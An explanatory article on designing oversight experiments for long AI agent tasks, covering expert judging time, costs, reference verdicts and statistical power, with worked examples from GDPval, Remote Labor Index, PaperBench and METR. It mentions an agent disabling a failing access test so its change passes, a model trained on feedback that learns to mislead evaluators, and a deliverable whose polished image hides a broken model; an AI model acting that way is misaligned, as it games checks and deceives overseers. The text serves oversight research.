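# Expert Cost, Judging Time and Statistical Power in Oversight Experiments on Long AI Agent Tasks

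## What an oversight experiment on long agent tasks consists of

An oversight experiment tests how well people can judge an AI system's work, and whether some kind of help makes them more accurate or faster. Such experiments belong to a research field called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the field's problem as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Early experiments used exam questions and short programs, which a person can judge in minutes. AI agents carry out tasks over many steps, for instance by running commands, editing files or browsing the web. The best of them now complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Judging work of that length takes far longer, and the people who can do it are expensive. Researchers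 can therefore collect only a few judgments, so chance alone can produce large differences in results between one way of judging and another.

### One software feature and its reviewers

For example, a user asks an agent to add an invoice export to a company's billing software, with the rule that staff may export only their own customers' invoices. An engineer would need about eight hours to build this. The agent reads the existing code, writes the export, runs the tests, fixes any failures and submits a code change. Reviewers then judge whether the change is acceptable.

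An episode is one such attempt, from the instruction to the submitted change, so an agent that tries the same task six times produces six episodes. The trajectory is the full record of an episode: the agent's messages, its actions and tool calls, and their results. The final product is what the agent submits, here the code change. Suppose the export works, but the agent switched off an access test that kept failing. Someone reading the trajectory can find the step where this happened, but someone reading only the final product has to notice one disabled test among several hundred changed lines.

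The eight hours are human working time, and the agent usually takes much less. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, uses the same convention in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of how long a task AI agents can complete. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. They don't know the code beforehand, so an engineer who already maintains the billing software might finish an "eight-hour" feature sooner. METR also counts a task as long only if the work is coherent, so it treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. In a long task, later steps depend on earlier ones, which is probably one reason such work is slow to judge.

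A condition is one of the ways of judging that the researchers compare. In one condition, engineers might get the code change, the trajectory and their ordinary tools. In another, they might also get an AI assistant that summarises the trajectory and points to suspicious steps. A judge is a person who gives a verdict on an episode within a condition. To score the judges, researchers need a reference verdict for each episode, which they treat as true. Accuracy is the share of judges' verdicts that agree with the reference verdicts.

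A judge who accepts a bad change makes a false positive error, and one who rejects a good change makes a false negative error. False positives are usually more worrying for oversight, and they can rise without anyone noticing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and they could write test cases and run the code. After the researchers trained the model on human feedback, evaluators approved its output more often although it was no more correct, and their false positive rate rose.

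### Sandwiching

Methods for scalable oversight are hard to test because they are meant for work that people cannot easily check. Unless researchers know the right verdict, they cannot tell whether a method led judges to it. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed a way around this problem, which she called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. In her coding example, researchers first fine-tune a model with demonstrations and feedback from expert software engineers, then try to match its performance using only people who cannot code. She also wanted evidence that the human work would not have to grow much if each task took 10 or 100 times longer to evaluate, which is close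 to the situation with long agent tasks today.

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental protocol. Non-experts supervise the model using the technique under study and may not use any expert help, including anything experts have already written. Experts take part only at the end of each cycle, when they evaluate how well the non-experts did.

Their own first experiment was a simplified version that used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so it needed no experts. The technique was ordinary conversation with a chat assistant. Four participants per task answered 100 questions in each condition. On MMLU, a set of specialised exam questions, their average accuracy was 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the assistant. On QuALITY, which asks about short stories of about 5,000 words, it was 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the assistant. The model's best results on its own were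 around 66% and 67%, so participants with the assistant did better than either the participants or the model alone. The researchers had recruited five people per task but dropped one from each group because those two already outperformed the model unaided. This preserved the sandwiching design, which requires a model that outperforms the unaided participants, but it also removed the people whom the assistant was least likely to help.

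The QuALITY half of this experiment is the closer model for long agent tasks. Its participants had the knowledge they needed, since any fluent, college-educated reader can answer the questions after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes. The researchers made them non-experts by giving them only five minutes. An engineer who reviews the invoice export may be in the same position, skilled enough to find the disabled test but without a spare afternoon to look for it. The "expert" in such a sandwiching experiment can be an equally skilled engineer with more time.

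### Where the expert hours go

An experiment can use expert time to set the reference verdicts, to judge in a condition, or both. Bowman and colleagues used none for either, because the answers already existed and the judges were supposed to be non-experts.

Other researchers economise by changing what people judge. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, applied sandwiching to web development but mainly scored a requirements document, on the grounds that reviewing a large codebase is costly and requires expertise. In most of the experiments, a language model played the non-expert user, and another checked the documents against lists of requirements. This made 37 test cases affordable. However, the main result measures how well a document captures a user's wishes, and provides little evidence about whether a person can judge the finished code.

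The invoice export has no answer key, and automated tests make a poor reference verdict for deciding whether a change is acceptable. METR (2026) had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 code changes by AI agents, without telling them who or what had written each change. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency among them. Even less of the judging can be automated when the work is open-ended. When METR updated its task suite in November 2026, its own staff had to score evaluations that AI models had designed, and the staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

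Experts also disagree with one another. The maintainers in METR's study reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only about 68% of them. Some of the shortfall may come from the set-up, because the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks and the issues were old. But the changes averaged only about 17 lines, and there is little reason to expect more agreement on eight hours of work.

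Errors in the reference verdict shrink the differences that researchers are trying to measure. Write *a* for a judge's true accuracy and *e* for the share of reference verdicts that are wrong, and assume that the two kinds of error are unrelated. The judge agrees with the reference when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 10% of reference verdicts are wrong, a true accuracy of 70% is measured as 66% and a true accuracy of 80% as 74%, so a real gain of 10 points appears as 8. If the judges share blind spots with the experts behind the reference, the judges can instead appear more accurate than they are.

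An oversight experiment needs expert time for both judging and reference verdicts. Suppose a team has 400 expert hours and each judgment takes 2 hours. That is enough for 200 judgments, 100 by unaided judges and 100 by judges with AI assistance. This 400-hour example, whose figures are all assumptions, covers only the judging. If each judgment concerns a different episode, and one further expert spends 2 hours on each reference verdict, the team needs another 400 hours before it can score any of the judges.

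### Judging time as an outcome

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris (2024) considers an AI that takes many actions, any one of which a person could understand given enough time, though spending that time on all of them would be too expensive. The developer has to decide how much human labour to spend on each action, and that decision determines how subtle a problem can be before reviewers miss it. Shlegeris thinks this case is more central than the one researchers often use to motivate scalable oversight, in which nobody could understand the AI's actions however long they looked. He grants that the distinction disappears for extremely subtle actions, where checking would cost more than the AI project's whole budget. For AI systems not much smarter than people, he finds it implausible that reviewers would miss a dangerous action if they spent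 that much checking it, but quite plausible that they would miss it with the scrutiny it actually gets.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is too hard for an expert to understand. They also quote Anthropic's prediction that human review "will become the bottleneck to AI development" if people cannot review code as fast as its model Claude writes it.

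If Shlegeris is right, an experiment should measure judging time as well as accuracy. Suppose the assistant in the 400-hour example left accuracy unchanged but cut each judgment from 2 hours to 1. The 200 hours on the assisted side would then cover 200 episodes instead of 100, and a company with a fixed number of reviewers could check twice as much agent work. Researchers who recorded only verdicts would conclude that the assistant was useless. A strict time limit also hides the time saved, because judges tend to use all the time they are given. A limit is reasonable when the question is how accurate people can be in a given time, but then the experiment can compare the two sides only on accuracy.

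Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, measured both. Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Each judged four answers with a standard display of the trajectory and four with a new interface, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked them to the evidence. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the standard display and 77.1% with the new one. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer took an average of 271 seconds with the standard display and 230 with the new one. However, participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale against 3.6. Faster review is not clearly an improvement if reviewers are also more confident in the wrong answers they accept,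 so time savings need to be interpreted alongside false positives.

### How sure a small study can be

Suppose that in the 400-hour example the unaided judges give 70 correct verdicts out of 100. Another 100 episodes would have produced a somewhat different number. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies in this way. For a proportion *p* from *n* independent judgments it is

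√(p(1 − p)/n),

which here gives √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors (more exactly 1.96) to each side of the result, so it runs from 61% to 79%. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

Suppose the assisted judges get 80 out of 100, with a standard error of 4.0 points. The difference is then 10 points. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 6.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from −2 to 22. Because this interval includes zero, the team cannot rule out, after 400 hours of expert work, that the assistant makes no difference.

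Studies, like judges, can produce false positives and false negatives. A false positive is a reported difference that does not exist, and researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of one. A false negative occurs when a study misses a real difference. Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if that difference is real. If assistance raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, the study in the 400-hour example would detect the improvement a little under 40% of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80% power. A short formula gives the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true difference that a study of a given size would detect with that power.

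The same arithmetic helps in reading published results. In METR's study of maintainers, pass rates from the automated tests were 24.2 points higher than those from the maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7. The interval runs from about 19 to 29 points, so the gap is hard to doubt. METR also estimated that the maintainers' pass rate was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly, but with a standard error of 5.5, that interval includes zero, and METR calls the evidence weak. Intervals can also be lopsided. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites an estimate that one model could complete tasks of about 12 human hours half the time, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She attributes the width to a nearly saturated benchmark, and adds that it contains few very long tasks.

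The accuracy figures from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues correspond to 35 and 37 correct verdicts out of 48. If we treat the verdicts as independent, a simplification because each person gave several, the interval for the difference runs from about −13 to 21 percentage points. The interval for the faster rejection of wrong answers also includes no change, and the researchers note that the study did not have high power. Such a result does not establish that people were faster at equal accuracy. To support that claim, a team needs an interval narrow enough to exclude any loss of accuracy it would care about. In the 400-hour example, if both groups of judges scored exactly 75%, the interval would still run from 12 points worse with assistance to 12 points better.

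## How long experts take to judge long agent work, and what it costs

The 400-hour example assumes that each judgment takes 2 hours. If each took 4 hours, the same 400 hours would produce 100 judgments instead of 200, and if each took 15 minutes, they would produce 1,600. A judging ratio helps compare tasks of different lengths. It is the time an expert needs to judge a piece of work divided by the time an expert needs to do the task. If an engineer takes 2 hours to judge an invoice export that takes 8 hours to build, the judging ratio is 0.25.

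Few studies publish both times. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, checked the original papers of about fifteen well-known agent benchmarks. Only one, GAIA, gave a clear figure for human working time at each level of difficulty. SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, three of the most widely used, gave none. Measuring working time as METR does, by paying professionals to do the tasks, is expensive. David Rein guessed in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that METR had spent at least tens of thousands of dollars on this for its main set of tasks, and possibly low hundreds of thousands. The hardest tasks METR used took people up to about ten hours.

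### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides the most informative pair of times. It is an OpenAI benchmark built from the real work of professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and industrial engineers. Experts graded AI models on 220 of its tasks. A grader from the relevant occupation read the request and any reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by a human professional, and justified the ranking. The grading was only partly blind, because models have recognisable styles and Grok occasionally identified itself by name.

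The professionals who contributed the tasks reported how long the work takes, and other experts in the same occupation checked those figures. The average was 404 minutes, a little under 7 hours. Software timed each expert's first grading of each task, which averaged 109 minutes. That gives a judging ratio of 109/404, or 0.27. Patwardhan and colleagues used the median US wage for each occupation to estimate an average cost of $361 for doing a task and $86 for grading it.

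The working time is the less certain of the two figures. Another table in the same paper gives a mean of 9.49 hours for these tasks, which would lower the ratio to 0.19. Self-reported times can also be too long. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of work from consulting, investment banking and law, experts carried out 96 tasks that they had neither written nor reviewed. The estimates averaged 1.70 hours, but the work took an average of 1.37 hours, so the estimates were about 24% too high. If GDPval's 404 minutes were also 24% too high, the true ratio would be about 0.33.

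Dividing one average by another also gives long tasks a lot of weight. If one task takes 2 hours to do and 1 to judge, and another takes 18 hours to do and 3 to judge, the averages are 10 hours and 2 hours, a ratio of 0.2. But the ratios for the two tasks are 0.5 and 0.17, which average 0.33. GDPval's tasks range from half an hour to 100 hours, with a median of 5 hours, so the ratio for a typical task could be quite different from 0.27.

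Judges in an oversight experiment also have a somewhat different job from GDPval's graders. The graders had to examine at least two deliverables, which takes longer than examining one, but they had a professional's version to compare with, which makes omissions easier to spot. They judged only final products, and reading the trajectory too would have added time.

Even after nearly two hours, experts often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and measured agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time and with an automated grader 66% of the time. Two people picking winners by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. When other experts regraded a sample of tasks that GPT-5 had lost to the human professional,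 about 23% of their ratings favored GPT-5's version. A single expert's verdict is therefore a weak reference for work of this kind.

Patwardhan and colleagues collected three outputs per task from each model and had three experts grade each output. Over 220 tasks, that makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At 109 minutes and $86 each, these comparisons take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000.

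The estimate of hours is probably too high, because the 109 minutes cover only first gradings, and an expert who grades a second output for the same task has already read the request and the reference files. Elsewhere in the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues report the average only as over an hour per comparison. At exactly one hour, the total would be 1,980 hours and about $94,000. The hourly price is probably too low. The $86 works out to about $47 an hour, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that median wages likely understate the market price of the very experienced people they recruited.

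The same figures show how judging limits what a company gains from AI. GPT-5 produced its deliverables about 90 times faster than the professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues then assumed that a professional reviews each deliverable and redoes the task whenever the model's version is not better than the human one, which happened 61% of the time. This reduces the speedup to 1.12 times. Better models would mean less redoing, but wouldn't necessarily shorten the reviews. If each review still took 109 minutes, even a model that never failed would make the work only about 3.6 times faster.

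### Projects that evaluators rejected in minutes

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, reported times that give a judging ratio about forty times smaller. Their benchmark has 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The professionals who originally did the projects reported spending 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. Evaluators compared an AI agent's deliverable with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. Up to three evaluators judged each project independently, and the majority verdict counted. One evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, which is 0.007 of the professionals' average time, or 0.02 for three evaluators together. Comparing two AI deliverables took 17.4 minutes.

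The quality of the work probably explains much of the difference from GDPval. At the time, the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard, and many failures were obvious, such as an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes. Evaluators had instructions to stop and fail a deliverable as soon as they found a flaw that made it unusable, and to spend no more than 20 minutes on each. Three evaluations for each of the 230 projects that Mazeika and colleagues used for scoring come to about 130 hours per agent, compared with GDPval's 3,600, even though the average project is about four times as long as a GDPval task.

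The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% in GDPval, but nearly all the deliverables failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time, so the high agreement is weak evidence that evaluators would reliably recognise good work.

Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluations to take longer as agents improve. An evaluator can reject a deliverable at the first serious flaw but can accept it only after checking everything that matters. Suppose a rejection takes 10 minutes and an acceptance takes 60. The average is about 11 minutes if 2.5% of deliverables pass and 35 minutes if half do. Oversight experiments often use a roughly even mix of good and bad episodes, so their average judging time should be closer to the longer of these two averages.

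The Center for AI Safety's 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reports that the best agent's share of acceptable projects had risen considerably, to 15.8%. Some failures had also become harder to see. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and malformed. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's results page, describes the manual evaluation as time-consuming and expensive, which makes it hard to test new agents often.

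### Research replications and other long reviews

Grading can also take days. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate a machine learning paper from scratch by writing the code, running the experiments and obtaining the paper's results. In early trials, an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt against a rubric, a list of requirements that the attempt either meets or fails. The rubrics for the 20 papers contain 8,316 requirements, or about 416 per paper. Starace and colleagues kept splitting the requirements until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. At 5 minutes each, 416 requirements would take about 35 hours.

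They also hired people who had or were pursuing machine learning PhDs to try to replicate some of the same papers. On three papers, the best attempts scored 41.4% on average after 48 hours of work, including time when experiments ran unattended. If grading takes 20 to 40 hours, the judging ratio for such an attempt is between 0.4 and 0.8. This estimate is loose because "tens of hours" gives only an order of magnitude. A complete replication would take much longer than 48 hours, so its ratio might be lower.

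PaperBench is slow to grade partly because its rubric demands so much detail. Developers can also write a rubric to make grading quick. For *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) had freelancers write 5 to 20 criteria for each of 322 simple jobs, and told them that each criterion should take at most a minute or two to check. A job should then take no more than 40 minutes to judge, although this is a design target and not a measured time. Yi and colleagues concede that quick, objective checks don't fully capture qualities such as taste and polish, which affect whether a client accepts the work.

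For *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three experienced machine learning engineers compared pairs of plans and code for testing AI agents, taking 68 minutes per case on average. If each engineer covered all 40 cases, the comparisons took 136 hours in total. Each engineer also had a two-hour training session, which added 6 hours.

Judging time also depends on how much time reviewers can spare. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases that a Los Angeles court decides without hearing from the defendant. Reviewers use a checklist to examine files averaging about 55 pages, so the task is a long document review, though not of agent work. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on a case, an estimate based on weekly caseload and staff hours. Trained law students who checked 188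 of the same court's cases took an average of 14.1 minutes per case. The court had granted judgment in all 188, but by majority verdict the students found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment and another 10% called for a smaller award.

A low judging ratio can therefore mean that work is easy to judge or that reviewers are missing problems. Four minutes is the time the court can spare, so it is a poor basis for planning a study that needs accurate verdicts. A judging ratio is most useful alongside the accuracy that judges reached in that time.

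### Whether the ratio changes with task length

Three of these studies allow at least a rough ratio:

| Study | Time to do the task | Time for one judgment | Judging ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 6.7 hours, self-reported and checked | 109 minutes, logged | 0.27 |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 28.9 hours, self-reported | 11.4 minutes, average under a 20-minute soft limit | 0.007 |
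| Starace and colleagues | 48 hours for a partial replication, from timesheets | tens of hours, rough estimate | 0.4 to 0.8 |

The ratio falls from the first row to the second and rises in the third. We can't infer much about the effect of task length from this, because the studies also differ in the kind of work, the quality of the AI's output and how thorough the judges had to be. Quality and thoroughness probably matter more than length. Evaluators could dismiss a 29-hour project after glancing at a corrupted file, while PaperBench's graders had to check hundreds of requirements even in a poor attempt.

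The ratio of judging time to working time could fall or rise as tasks get longer. It could fall because part of the judging time is fixed, since the judge has to read the request and learn the background however long the task is. If that takes 30 minutes and each hour of work takes another 12 minutes to check, the ratio is 0.70 for a one-hour task, 0.26 for an eight-hour task and 0.21 for a 40-hour task. The ratio could rise because parts of a long task can conflict with one another. If each hour of work produces one part, an eight-hour task has 28 pairs of parts that might conflict and a 40-hour task has 780. No judge checks every pair, but if a judge checks even a modest share of them, the ratio rises with length.

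Researchers could settle this by recording both times for every task within one study. METR asked the maintainers in its code-review study how long each review took and how long they would need to write the change from scratch, which are the right two questions. If *L* is the time to do a task and *t* the time to judge it, researchers can then fit

log t = α + β log L.

The ratio falls as tasks get longer if the slope β is below 1, and rises if β is above 1. GDPval's tasks vary enough in length to estimate β, but it can't be estimated from an average over all 220 tasks. The comparison would also need episodes of similar quality and judges who were about equally accurate on short and long tasks.

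Even if the ratio of judging time to task time falls as tasks get longer, a fixed budget will cover fewer judgments unless judging time barely grows. Suppose the tasks in the 400-hour example took 40 hours instead of 8. With a slope of 1, each judgment would take 10 hours and the budget would cover only 40. With a slope of 0.5, the ratio would fall by more than half, but each judgment would still take about 4.5 hours and the budget would cover 89.

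### What experts are paid

Pay varies as much as judging time. GDPval's grading costs imply about $47 an hour, but that figure is calculated from national wage data, not from what OpenAI paid. Projects in the Remote Labor Index cost an average of $632.60 for 28.9 hours of work, or about $22 an hour, but that is the price of doing freelance projects, not judging them. Four hundred hours cost about $9,000 at $22 an hour and $60,000 at $150 an hour.

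The $150 rate comes from METR (2026), which paid it to experienced open-source developers in an early 2025 experiment on whether AI tools made them faster. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. METR cut the rate to $50 when it began a larger follow-up in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks.

More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR thinks recruitment became harder mainly because developers now expected more from AI, and that the lower pay likely contributed. Since both changed between the two experiments, the data cannot show how much each mattered. METR considers the resulting estimate of AI's effect unreliable. Its ideas for future experiments include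 making them shorter and more intense, possibly with higher pay.

An oversight experiment with an unaided condition may face the same problem. Experts who normally review code with an AI assistant may refuse to spend days without one, and those who refuse may be the ones who benefit most from the assistant. The experiment would then underestimate the assistant's value. Cutting the cost of judging by $100 an hour saves $40,000 over 400 hours, but the saving isn't worthwhile if the remaining judges no longer represent the people the study is about.

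Hourly pay gives judges no reason to rush but little reason to be careful, so METR paid its maintainers an hourly rate plus a bonus if their peers rated their reviews as high quality.

### The cost equation

The total cost of an oversight experiment is approximately

C = E(r + v + Jhw) + F.

Here *E* is the number of episodes, *r* the cost of running the agent once, *v* the cost of one reference verdict, *J* the number of judgments per episode, *h* the hours per judgment and *w* the hourly wage. *F* covers recruitment, training and other costs that don't depend on the number of episodes. If the conditions differ in judging time or pay, *Jhw* becomes a sum with one term per condition.

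The cost of running agents used to be negligible but may not stay that way. Mazeika and colleagues spent an average of $2.34 per deliverable in 2025. For the 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to $50 per project for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5. Starace and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour attempt at one PaperBench paper costs $400, excluding grading. Rubrics can also be expensive. Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks to write and review, and a team pays for each rubric once per task, however many episodes it collects.

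Take 200 episodes with one judgment each, at 2 hours per judgment and $100 an hour, halfway between METR's two rates. Assume that each run costs $50, that one expert spends 2 hours on each reference verdict, and that ten people each need 2 hours of paid training. The total is

200 × ($50 + $200 + $200) + $2,000 = $92,000.

The judging and the reference verdicts each account for $40,000 of this. The agent's runs cost $10,000, but at $400 each they would cost $80,000, as much as the other two combined.

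At $50 per run, a new episode with one judgment costs $450, while a second judgment on an existing episode costs $200 because the run and the reference verdict are already paid for. Whether the second judgment is worth $200 depends on how much judges disagree.

### The 400-hour example with reference verdicts included

The 400-hour example assumes that judging the eight-hour invoice export takes 2 hours, a judging ratio of 0.25, which is close to GDPval's 0.27. So far, the 400 hours have covered only the judging. If they must also cover the reference verdicts, with one judgment per episode, the study shrinks quickly. The last column of the table shows the margin of error (half the width of the 95% confidence interval) for the difference between accuracies of 70% and 80%.

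| Who sets the reference verdict | Expert hours per episode | Episodes in total | Episodes per condition | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone outside the budget | 2 | 200 | 100 | ±12 points |
| One expert, 2 hours | 4 | 100 | 50 | ±17 points |
| Three experts, 2 hours each | 8 | 50 | 25 | ±24 points |
| One expert, 8 hours | 10 | 40 | 20 | ±27 points |

The second row is probably a worse compromise than it looks, because its expert has the same skills and the same 2 hours as the unaided judges and is likely to make about as many mistakes. If 30% of the reference verdicts are wrong and the errors are unrelated to the judges', a true improvement from 70% to 80% would be measured as one from 58% to 62%. The study would then have to detect a 4-point difference with a 17-point margin of error.

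A majority vote of three such experts would be right about 78% of the time if their errors were independent, and the 10-point improvement would appear as slightly under 6 points. An expert who spends 8 hours, as long as it would take to build the feature, might be right 95% of the time. The improvement would then appear as 9 points, but there would be only 20 episodes per condition.

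## How large a difference a small study can detect

An oversight experiment with 20 episodes per condition would miss a real improvement from 70% to 80% about nine times in ten. Researchers can calculate this risk, and the smallest improvement their study could detect, before they use any expert time.

### The minimum detectable effect

Suppose that each condition has its own set of *n* episodes and that each episode gets one judgment. If researchers repeated the study many times, the measured differences in accuracy would form a bell curve around the true difference, with a spread equal to the standard error. Researchers call a difference significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors gives only 50% power, because half of the bell curve falls short of the threshold. For 80% power, the centre of the curve has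 to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, since 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. Therefore

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error ≈ 2.8 × standard error.

When both accuracies are near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/n + 0.25/n), and the minimum detectable effect is about 1.98/√n.

| Episodes per condition | Judging time at 2 hours each | Minimum detectable effect |
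|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 hours | 44 points |
| 50 | 200 hours | 28 points |
| 100 | 400 hours | 20 points |
| 200 | 800 hours | 14 points |
| 400 | 1,600 hours | 10 points |

The 400-hour example is the third row. Because of the square root, halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many episodes.

A study can detect somewhat smaller differences when accuracy is far from 50%, because verdicts then vary less. If unaided judges are right 70% of the time, 100 episodes per condition are enough to detect a 16-point improvement (to 86%) or a 19-point drop (to 51%). Detecting an improvement from 70% to 80% would take about 290 episodes per condition and 1,160 hours of judging.

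These are differences in measured accuracy, which errors in the reference verdicts shrink. If a share *e* of the reference verdicts is wrong and the errors are unrelated to those of the judges, the true difference must be 1/(1 − 2*e*) times as large to be detected. Suppose the 400 hours in the example also have to cover the reference verdicts. If one expert spends 2 hours on each verdict, the study has 50 episodes per condition, but if 30% of those verdicts are wrong, the smallest true difference it can detect is about 70 points. If the expert instead spends 8 hours on each and is wrong 5% of the time, the study has only 20 episodes per condition, but it can detect a true difference of 49 points. The slower verdicts are the better use of the hours, although neither study could detect an improvement of a realistic size.

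*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of calculation for automated benchmarks. A team that cannot add questions can still calculate the minimum detectable effect and decide whether the evaluation is worth running. In Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point difference between two AI models takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. At 2 hours per judgment, 1,000 judgments in each of two conditions would take 4,000 expert hours.

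### Confidence intervals for small samples

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. With few observations, or with an accuracy close to 0% or 100%, the approximation can be poor. The formula also estimates the standard error from the observed proportion, so if all 20 verdicts are correct, the estimated standard error and the width of the interval are both zero. If 19 of 20 are correct, the interval extends to 105%.

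Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations with known true accuracies to measure how often such intervals contain the true value. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and the percentage was lower for smaller samples. Bootstrap intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling the observed data, also contained the true accuracy too rarely.

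The simulated accuracies were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so they include the extreme values where the usual formula is worst. The formula works well for a true accuracy of 70% and 100 judgments, with coverage very close to 95%. For a true accuracy of 90% and 20 judgments, coverage is only about 88%, mainly because 12% of samples have a perfect score, which produces an interval of zero width.

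Three alternatives are easy to calculate with standard software:

- The Wilson interval tests every possible true accuracy, using the standard error that this accuracy would imply, and keeps those compatible with the result. For an observed proportion *p* and *z* = 1.96, it is

  [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

  Its centre is the proportion that researchers would get after adding about two correct and two incorrect verdicts to the data.

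- The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, uses the binomial distribution directly. It contains the true value at least 95% of the time for any sample size, but is often wider than it needs to be.

- A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, usually one that treats all accuracies as equally likely, and updates it with the data. After *c* correct and *w* wrong verdicts, the result is a Beta(1 + c, 1 + w) distribution, and the interval contains its middle 95%.

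| Result | Usual formula | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 15 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 20% | 0% to 22% | 0% to 21% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 75% to 100% | 76% to 99% |
| 70 of 100 | 61% to 79% | 60% to 78% | 60% to 79% | 60% to 78% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval. Their main simulation gives the Bayesian interval an advantage, because it drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the method assumes. With other simulated distributions, the Bayesian interval's coverage was still generally no worse than the usual formula's. To compare two groups, they recommend a Bayesian interval for the difference and mention a frequentist alternative that combines two Wilson intervals. In the 400-hour example, with 70 and 80 correct verdicts out of 100, this combined interval runs from −2 to 22 points, the same as the usual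 one. The choice of method matters much more with 15 or 20 episodes.

### None of 15 code changes

The first row of the table is a real result from METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), in which an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's success rate on the developers' automated tests was 38%, plus or minus 19 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 57%. METR's staff then reviewed one code change for each of 15 tasks and found that none could be merged without substantial extra work.

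According to the changelog, the original graph incorrectly showed an interval from 0 to 0 for this result, which is what the usual formula gives. The exact interval goes up to 22%, because if 22% of the agent's changes were mergeable, 15 failures in a row would still happen about 2.5% of the time. The study therefore shows that most of the agent's changes to these projects were not ready to merge, though one in five could still have been.

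It is less clear how far the automated tests overstated the agent's success. Four of the 15 changes had passed the tests, so the comparison is between 27% and 0%. If we treat the two sets of verdicts as independent, the combined Wilson interval for the difference runs from 1 to 52 points and just excludes zero. That assumption is a simplification, because both sets concern the same changes. Fisher's exact test, a more cautious method for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.10, which is not significant. Since two reasonable methods disagree, the sample is too small to settle the question.

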